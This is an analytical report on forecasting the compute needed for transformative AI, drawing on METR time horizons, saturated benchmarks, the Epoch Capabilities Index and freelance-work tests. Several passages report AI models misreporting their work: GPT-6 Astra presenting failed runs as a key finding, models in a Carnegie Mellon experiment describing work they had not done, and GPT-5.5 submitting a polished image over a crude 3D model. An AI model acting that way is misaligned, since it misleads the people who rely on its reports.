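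Ruling out the short-horizon anchor would take a model that was trained on short examples with the equivalent of well over 1e31 FLOP using 2020 algorithms and still wasn't transformative. Grok 4's training used the equivalent of about 1e30 FLOP. The evidence so far shows only that doing seconds-long tasks isn't enough to transform the economy, and Cotra didn't claim it was.

The trend also doesn't settle which anchor is right. If a model could double its time horizon only by training on examples twice as long, then under Cotra's formula each doubling would take twice the compute, or 0.30 orders of magnitude more, for the same model size and number of examples. The increases in the table are all larger than that, so developers could have been training on longer examples all along. GPT-4 suggests that they didn't need to at first. But time horizons began growing faster around the time developers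 started reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which fits Cotra's view that models need to train on long tasks to learn to do them.

### Do the tasks represent real work?

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, which adds between 2.3 and 4.4 orders of magnitude to the compute it needs.

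The November update included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such work too. This weakness matters more for automating AI research as a whole than for an Automated Coder.

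Even within AI research, ordinary work is harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore roughly two or three hours, at most a fifth of the limit of METR's older tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam found that estimates of the 80% horizon based on METR's method were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He says this gap is growing.

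OpenAI's figures suggest faster improvement. In March, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The horizon on real work therefore at least doubled in seven months, as METR's long-run trend would predict. Naam may still be right about 80% success, which depends on eliminating occasional failures. If both are right, the estimate of compute needed for each doubling is sound, but the starting point is too high.

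### Reliability and measurement error

A company can't rely on an AI that fails half the time. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. In the example above, where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success adds two doublings, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures model already uses the 80% series. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

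The human times are also uncertain, and METR's average leaves out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude of compute. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon corresponds to more compute, between 1.2 and 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is about as much as going from 16 hours to a working month.

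The trend itself could be biased if METR tended to hire stronger people for its harder tasks. The longest tasks would then take an average professional longer than the recorded times suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Was the recent growth a one-off?

Kokotajlo favors the explanation that growth has been faster since 2024 because companies have expanded reinforcement learning at a pace they can't sustain. In December 2025 he expected the doubling time to start returning to its long-run average soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026 that estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, includes a similar scenario, in which the doubling time is seven months by the end of the year. If growth does slow like this, the seven-month row of the table is the better guide to future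 compute costs.

Greenblatt's observations partly support this. He had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate and included no very large jumps. The expansion of reinforcement learning could therefore explain a modest speed-up, but his observations don't suggest that expanding it further would keep shortening the doubling time.

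The slowdown had not appeared by the end of the reliable series, since Claude Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend in February 2026. Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled by October 2026, which is further evidence against a slowdown. The doubling is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties progress to compute, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A sharp increase in Anthropic's compute for experiments could explain the doubling within the model, but METR thought the main cause was AI's help with research, which the model leaves out.

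Their projections assume that compute growth slows and AI's help doesn't make up for it. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, they expect a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies, though neither delay changes the compute requirement.

### How long is long enough?

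In the bottom row of the table, choosing 100 working years instead of one month raises the requirement by almost seven orders of magnitude. Alexander favours the low end because many employees may stay at an AI company for less than a year, so successive people who each work for months can evidently do valuable research. He reports that the AI Futures team put the horizon needed for AI to start seriously improving itself at between a few weeks and a few months, although the matching figure on METR's chart could be very different.

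METR's definition of a task makes that conversion difficult. The people it hires have little background knowledge, so a one-month task is what a new employee could do in a month, while an experienced programmer uses years of knowledge about the company's code. Long projects also rarely come in self-contained pieces. In *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a discussion of the measure's limits, one contributor argues that most tasks of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so longer ones cost more to build and their results mean less. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if researchers had measured it regularly.

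A one-month horizon on a company's own projects seems a reasonable minimum for an Automated Coder, since companies already divide most of their programming into pieces of that size or smaller. If Naam's factor of 33 is right, that horizon corresponds to almost three working years on METR's tasks, or 8.4 doublings from 16 hours. An Automated Coder would then require between about 3e31 and 2e34 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

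## What do saturated benchmarks say about compute requirements?

In July 2025 the best AI models solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. These gains are stronger evidence that Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute than that they overestimated the compute needed for transformative AI. A near-perfect score shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but it doesn't show how much more compute full automation would take.

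To turn a benchmark score into a compute requirement, a forecaster has to know how much effective compute the score corresponds to and what score a model would need to do the work in question. Researchers can roughly estimate the compute, but nobody knows the required score.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems in Tier 4, which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI published two of the problems as samples and tested models on the other 48.

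| Model | Released | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the test's launch | July 2025 or earlier | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

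The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. They are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch AI had changed the test. In June it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

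This makes the apparent doubling between March and April hard to interpret. If GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 18 of the 48 problems, got no points on the faulty ones, it would have scored between 44% and 73% on a corrected set of 41 problems, depending on how many of the 12 repaired problems it solved. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been anywhere from 2 to 31 points better.

The 12 repaired problems can't fully explain the rise since July 2025. The best model at launch scored about 5%, or two or three problems, and would have scored at most 37% even if credited with all 12.

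### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The non-profit ARC Prize, which makes the test, found that people can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Models take the test through a harness, which is software that connects them to the games and controls what they can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September.

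ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and shortens long histories using the developer's methods. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved with both harnesses. The adapter's higher score therefore came from better use of run-time compute rather than more of it.

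ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did. Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while adapter scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. All of these scores came from one trained model, so the same training compute produced scores from 17.5% to 99.9%.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is the fair measure of the pace of progress, because the harness stayed the same. The 99.9% score is more relevant to estimating what a given amount of training can achieve, because Cotra's definition of a requirement allows researchers years to find the best way to use a model. But the older models might also have scored higher with a harness suited to them, so the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% combines progress in training with progress in the software around the model.

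### What a full score leaves open

Statisticians call a measurement censored when the true value is beyond the range the instrument can measure. A bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kg shows that a heavier person weighs at least 150 kg, but not how much more. Benchmark scores become censored as they approach 100%, which Epoch AI finds usually happens within one to three years.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the loss of precision using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150 and the best models gain about 14 points a year. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, with a margin of error of 0.75 points either way, equal to about three weeks of progress. A score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, with a margin of 4 points either way, equal to more than three months of progress. A score of 100% sets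 no upper limit on a model's ECI.

Its author warned against trusting the exact curves, and later scores justify the warning. GPT-5.5 has an index of only 158.7, yet it scored about 75% on the corrected problems. The corrections probably made the test easier for capable models, which would shift the whole curve.

Once models score near the maximum on a test, researchers need a harder one to measure further progress. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3%, although it gets nearly everything right on an easier mathematics test. Neither result shows how much compute it would take to go from 3% to 50%.

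A full score puts an upper limit on the compute needed for the tasks in that test. It would put an upper limit on the compute needed for full automation only if those tasks were as hard as the hardest paid work. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is human-level in general.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

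A score can also be too high because a model has seen the problems, or too low because the marking is wrong. Contamination was a worry for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. Models trained on the 28 should do better on them, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those and 50% of the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

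That is good evidence against simple memorisation, at least up to March 2026. It doesn't rule out that developers trained on many similar problems, which would raise scores on both groups.

The coding test SWE-bench Verified had both faults. It asks models to fix real bugs in published software, and developers quoted it in most of their announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and stopped treating the test as a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of them had checks that reject correct solutions.

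Those faulty tasks are about 16% of the test. A model that fixed every bug properly could therefore score as low as 84%, while a model that remembered the accepted fixes could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might mean better programming or better recall. Ho and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that scores on this test were worse than useless for predicting METR's time horizons, although most of METR's tasks also involve software.

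### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is meant to keep measuring progress after individual tests fill up. In June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method behind it, which Ho and colleagues call a Rosetta Stone for benchmarks, assumes that every model has one level of ability, C, and every test has a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

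A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and the parameter a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer program fits C, D and a to all the known scores. Many models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, which puts all the tests on one scale. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, with no maximum.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest tests. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores provide little information about difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate it. A test that seems years from being solved can then be solved within months without any change in the pace of progress.

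In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible abilities for each AI model instead of a single best value. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The change makes it easier to tell whether one model is ahead of another, but it still doesn't show how index scores relate to performance on real work. Later that month Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and even the two at the top of the index fell short of its standard for an employee.

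Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in an earlier version of the data. In their best fit, the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, a few months before reasoning models appeared. That date is uncertain, because in simulated data with no acceleration their method still detected one 38% of the time.

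The index can rise steadily even when a particular test saturates suddenly. At 14 points a year, the index rises by about 16 points in the 14 months that Tier 4 took to go from 5% to 97.6%. Test scores change slowly at the bottom of the curve and very quickly in the middle, so readers who follow a single test see long periods of failure and then rapid improvement.

### Converting points into compute

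An extra unit of C takes about 2.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, according to the Llama comparison that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their scale and 20 points above it on the index, so one unit is about 24 points. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore corresponds to about nine points.

The table shows what this implies for two versions of the Llama comparison and for the average of all the families. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The last column multiplies Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 by the gain since then, which gives the compute needed to match Fable 5 with roughly 2022 algorithms.

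| Basis | Points per OOM | OOMs a year at 14 points | OOMs from GPT-4 to Fable 5 | Fable 5's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4e28 FLOP |
| Average | 9 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2e29 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 7e30 FLOP |

Even the lowest of these rates is above the 1.1 OOMs a year that Crox used, and all are several times higher than Davidson's original 0.4. Some of the difference comes from run-time compute, because the index gives full credit for answers that took very long chains of reasoning. The table converts that credit into training compute as if it came from training a larger model.

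The conversion also extrapolates far from little data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* attributes gaps in its data on recent models partly to the lack of compute figures for closed models. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129, more than 30 points below Fable 5. Measured gains within the Llama 3.1 family also shrink with size. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and going to 405 billion added another 3.5. If Meta trained all three models on about the same amount of text, the gain per order of magnitude of compute fell from about 11 points to fewer than 5. The smallest model's score is too uncertain to be sure of this drop, but if it is real, any target on the index requires more compute than the average suggests.

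A more basic problem is that the method can't detect a lower requirement, because it attributes to better algorithms any gain that larger training runs don't explain. If models score higher than expected for their training compute, the estimates of algorithmic progress and effective compute go up, while the estimated requirement stays the same. To learn about the requirement, researchers would have to specify in advance what score transformative AI needs.

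In the table's average row, Davidson's 1e36 FLOP corresponds to an index of about 225 and Crox's 2e32 to about 190, both far above any model in the data. Nobody knows what a model at either level could do, so we can't tell from the scores which threshold is closer to the truth. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, but those time horizons are also test results.

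### Forecasts that were too low

Ho and colleagues checked how well their method would have worked if applied in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. A linear fit to the scores up to then slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every model that set a record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. Because reasoning changed how much capability a given training run yields, the underestimate reflects the pace of growth in effective compute.

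Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* made a more cautious estimate in 2025, about existing models only. In 32 runs on the easier tiers, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, including only one that no other model's runs had solved. More attempts had almost stopped helping. Less than a year later, Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers. Part of the apparent ceiling came from errors in the test, since the June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed 5, together more than 40% of the total. The rest disappeared with newly trained models, as one would expect if extra run-time compute can replace only a limited amount of training.

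ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people to finish its games, even when they succeeded. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed with the adapter. Forecasts of the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, have not been too low. In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought the year's best score would most likely be 170 to 175 and gave about a 45% chance to a higher one. If scores rise 14 points a year from Fable 5's in June, the best score will be only about 170 by December.

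A surprising benchmark result would be evidence about the compute requirement if someone had already estimated how much compute the task needs. Cotra did this once, estimating 2e25 FLOP for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in about an hour. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly close match, since people spent about ten minutes on each game. Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 1e30 FLOP, 50,000 times her estimate. Eight months after Grok 4's release, the best model still scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

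Taken literally, this suggests that her formula allows too little compute for learning new skills quickly, which would be a reason to raise the requirement. But no developer had spent that compute on learning games, and the gap between the two harnesses shows that the launch scores may have understated what the models could do. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a higher requirement, though it is the only one here that directly tests an old compute estimate.

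## Does uneven ability mean that full automation needs more compute?

Uneven ability probably raises the compute needed for full automation, because that compute must be enough for the hardest tasks. Uneven ability matters much less for automating most work. By mid-2026 the best AI agent did 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as paid professionals had. Two interpretations fit this result equally well. One implies that doing 99% of the projects would take about 1e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the other implies about 1e36.

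### From one threshold to many

Recent models have not improved at everything together, which weakens the case for a single threshold. GPT-6 Astra solves almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI asked Astra to run a small pilot experiment, it set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

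Benchmarks understate this unevenness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on single-subject versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nine points on the main index correspond to about one OOM of compute, so if the subject scales are comparable, the difference is only about two-thirds of an OOM. But both scores come from tasks that are easy to mark, unlike the pilot experiment.

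It is more realistic to give each task its own threshold. Davidson's effective FLOP gap was a step in this direction, but he joined his two points, 20% and 100% of tasks, with one smooth curve. Suppose instead that the thresholds form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with median m and a standard deviation of s OOMs. The share of tasks that AI can do with effective compute c is then:

share = Φ((log₁₀ c − log₁₀ m) ÷ s)

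Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. A small s means AI goes from doing few tasks to doing nearly all of them with little extra compute. If s is large, or if there is a separate cluster of very hard tasks, the last tasks take much more compute to automate.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and web apps. The researchers mostly work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. Each project includes the client's brief and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work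 to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. A commenter under the article by Hong and colleagues says the test has 240 projects, so Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of them.

Some of the increase came from better conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

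Projects that took people longer were not harder for the models. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. On this kind of work, length is not what makes tasks hard for the models, so forecasters can't tell which tasks will be automated last by extending METR's time horizons.

We can estimate s from the two results, 2.5% and 15.8%, which lie about 2 and 1 standard deviations below the median of a bell curve. Effective compute grew by about one OOM in the eight months between the results, assuming the 1.5 OOMs a year that the Epoch Capabilities Index implies. One standard deviation, s, is therefore about one OOM.

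The table starts from 4e28 FLOP, the assumed 2026 training run converted to 2022 algorithms. The middle column uses one bell curve for all projects. In the last column, 90% of projects follow such a curve, and the other 10% follow a separate curve with a median six OOMs above the 2026 run. The six is invented, but both columns match the observed results.

| Share of projects AI can do | One bell curve | Last 10% much harder |
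|---|---|---|
| 16% (Fable 5) | 4e28 FLOP | 4e28 FLOP |
| 50% | 4e29 | 5e29 |
| 80% | 3e30 | 6e30 |
| 90% | 8e30 | 3e32 |
| 99% | 9e31 | 8e35 |

The two columns differ by about a factor of two up to 80%, but by almost 10,000-fold at 99%, although nine projects in ten are about equally hard in both. At Crox's growth rate, AI would reach 99% three years after the 2026 run in the first case and six to seven years after it in the second.

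Even the first column may be too low. If half of the movement along the bell curve came from better software and bigger budgets, one OOM of compute moved the models only half a standard deviation. One standard deviation is then two OOMs, and reaching 99% of projects would take about 2e35 FLOP, even without a cluster of unusually hard projects.

### Work for an employer

Freelance projects come with a written brief, but staff usually have to work out for themselves what a task requires. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well six models could do this on 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

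Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee. Hong and colleagues still counted every task as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 studied many samples of Epoch AI's house style and then drew a chart too crowded to read.

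A model can meet most requirements and still finish almost no tasks. If a task has ten independent requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 65%, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 90% per requirement it finishes 35% of tasks, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic explains why the share of tasks finished can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

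None of the six models in a second round in November met Epoch AI's standard either, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

Finding the right information seems to be one of the harder skills. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test that compares AI work with that of experienced professionals, gives the model every detail it needs in the prompt, and the best models were already approaching the experts. In GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, models have to find the details themselves. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where Kan, Megalaa and colleagues expect AI to be most valuable (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). In one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company.

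The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out in November, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology but don't explain the zeros in finance and law.

### Why the last tasks might need far more compute

Learning on the job is the best candidate for a skill with its own high threshold. To test it, Epoch AI had agents play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and keep their own notes. Good players try many kinds of deck. The agents used few of the 32 broad types Epoch AI counted, and newer models didn't clearly explore more than older ones. The agents struggled even with a detailed strategy guide. If developers can teach this skill only with training examples that last weeks or months, Cotra's formula raises the compute requirement by several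 OOMs.

Long and open-ended work also provides less data for reinforcement learning, since a month-long project yields only one result. Such work is hard to grade too, partly because a judge has to open the files in professional software. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while the human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured.

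The tasks left to people can also limit how much output grows. If they make up 10% of the work, output can rise at most tenfold. That would probably count as transformative, but automating 90% of the work would not meet Davidson's definition of full automation.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-developed argument for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. He estimated that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past average rate, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

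Erdil's argument from uneven ability uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research on the web. Erdil expected this advantage to shrink further as AI moves on to tasks that evolution shaped the brain to do well. He concluded that AI would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. By his figures, all human brains together perform about 1e25 FLOP per second, around 2,500 times the combined capacity of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024.

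However, this is a requirement for running AI, and it barely limits what the training requirement could be. Erdil thought the world might have chips performing 1e26 FLOP per second in 20 years. A developer using 1% of them for four months could train a model with 1e31 physical FLOP, 20,000 times as much as Grok 4. His date is therefore consistent with a wide range of training requirements. It also depends on a slowdown that had not occurred at the leading developers by November 2026, when Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

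A more radical view is that larger language models will never acquire the missing skills, so full automation needs a different kind of system. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the Remote Labor Index, told The Lowdown Blog (2026) that whether AI needs minor changes or fundamental breakthroughs is "the key question in the AI field at the moment". If it needs breakthroughs, Yudkowsky's objection to compute-based forecasts applies to the last tasks to be automated, and a compute threshold measured with 2022 algorithms is of little use for them.

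### Replies

Forecasters who accept Cotra's view that automating AI research would be enough can ignore most of the long tail of tasks, since AI research doesn't involve tasks like animating adverts. Erdil disagrees because he thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point over the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months without much more compute.

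AI agents' ability is also uneven across AI research tasks, though perhaps less so. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Even 25% is far above the zeros in finance and law on GDPx, though OpenAI chose the tasks and measured the results itself.

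Independent tests of AI systems' research ability are less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot. Inc. Russia describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open problems set by specialists from American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the specialists' conditions. The judge rejected 114 for poor scientific integrity, mostly because the models described work they had not done.

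More time didn't help the weaker systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for 19.5 hours on average and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra worked for a median of 1.3 hours and produced 11 papers without violations. But Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

AI has also passed several limits that looked firm. In 2026 HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quoted a remark that rates on the Remote Labor Index were still below 5% after six months, shortly before Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all in the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an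 estimated 85% for top players. Models therefore played the basic level well much sooner than the hardest one, as a spread of thresholds would predict.

Physical work may not need as much specialized data as forecasters feared. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it never trained for. It also beat most purpose-built systems on a simulated two-armed robot. This suggests that general training can carry over to some of the tail of hard-to-automate tasks, although a simulation is much simpler than a building site.

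Finally, some missing skills may depend on how developers train a model rather than how much compute they use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, a fault he thought developers had already fixed. If a newer model can lose a skill that older ones had, a lack of compute is unlikely to be the cause. Better training methods would then reduce the compute these tasks require, or count as faster algorithmic progress, but they could take years to find.

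### Observations that would separate the two views

The table compares what to expect if the last tasks need more training compute and if they need better data or methods.

| Observation | Last tasks need more compute | Last tasks need better data or methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained the same way at different sizes | The larger one does clearly better on the weakest tasks | Both fail at much the same tasks |
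| New data or training methods at a fixed size | Little change on the weakest tasks | A large gain on the weakest tasks |
| Successive models on a fixed set of tasks | The weakest tasks improve steadily as runs grow | The weakest tasks barely improve for years, then jump |

The evidence so far is mixed. The lack of progress in exploring the board game fits the right-hand column. Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index is almost double that of Opus 4.8, which may fit the middle column, since Fable 5's higher price per token suggests a larger model. But Fable 5 also had three times the budget, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model. Meta's Llama models share a recipe across several sizes, so they would allow a cleaner comparison, but they are probably too weak to complete any of the projects. The developers of the best models could run the same comparison on their own models.

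The Remote Labor Index can also be used to test the shape of the tail. If effective compute keeps growing by 1.5 OOMs a year and all projects lie on one bell curve, the best agent should complete about 40% of them at the end of 2026 and 90% around the end of 2027. If the rate is still near 20% at the end of 2026, that would mean the spread is much wider than one OOM. If the last 10% of projects are much harder, the early results would look the same, but the best agent would not reach 90% until early 2029.

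## How did forecasting groups revise their estimates?

Since 2020 forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, mostly because they changed their minds about how fast effective compute would grow. Few of them published a new figure for the compute requirement. Crox tested a lower requirement and faster growth separately in Davidson's model and found that the lower requirement brought the date forward more.

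The table lists the main revisions. Epoch AI built two of the models. Its Direct Approach (2023) estimates the compute requirement from how closely language models can imitate human writing, and its economic model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how automation would change investment and output. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had no earlier estimate to revise, but its 2022 forecasting tournament produced new values for some of Cotra's inputs.

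| Forecaster | Before | After | Main reason given | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2050; 1e35 FLOP | 2040; no new figure | Automating AI research would be enough | Target and requirement, some growth |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's 2050 and 1e35 | 2043; 1e36 | Bigger budgets, and AI that speeds up research | Growth faster; target and requirement higher |
| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's 2040 and 1e36 | Late 2028; 2e32 | New growth data, and AI research that models could already do | Growth and requirement |
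| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, 2023 | About 5e34 | About 1e32; 2029 | The method gives an upper limit; new growth data | Requirement and growth |
| Epoch AI, *GATE*, 2025 | Cotra's distribution | 3e36 with 2025 algorithms; 2034 | A rough central estimate from Cotra's anchors | Requirement higher, growth faster |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder | About 2032 | AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | Mostly growth |
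| FRI tournament, 2022 | Cotra's 2050 | About 2090 | Slower growth in spending and chip performance | Growth only |

The two compute requirements for the Direct Approach are calculated from Epoch AI's central inputs. Cotra's later statements cover dates and task lengths and give no new compute figure.

### Splitting growth from requirement

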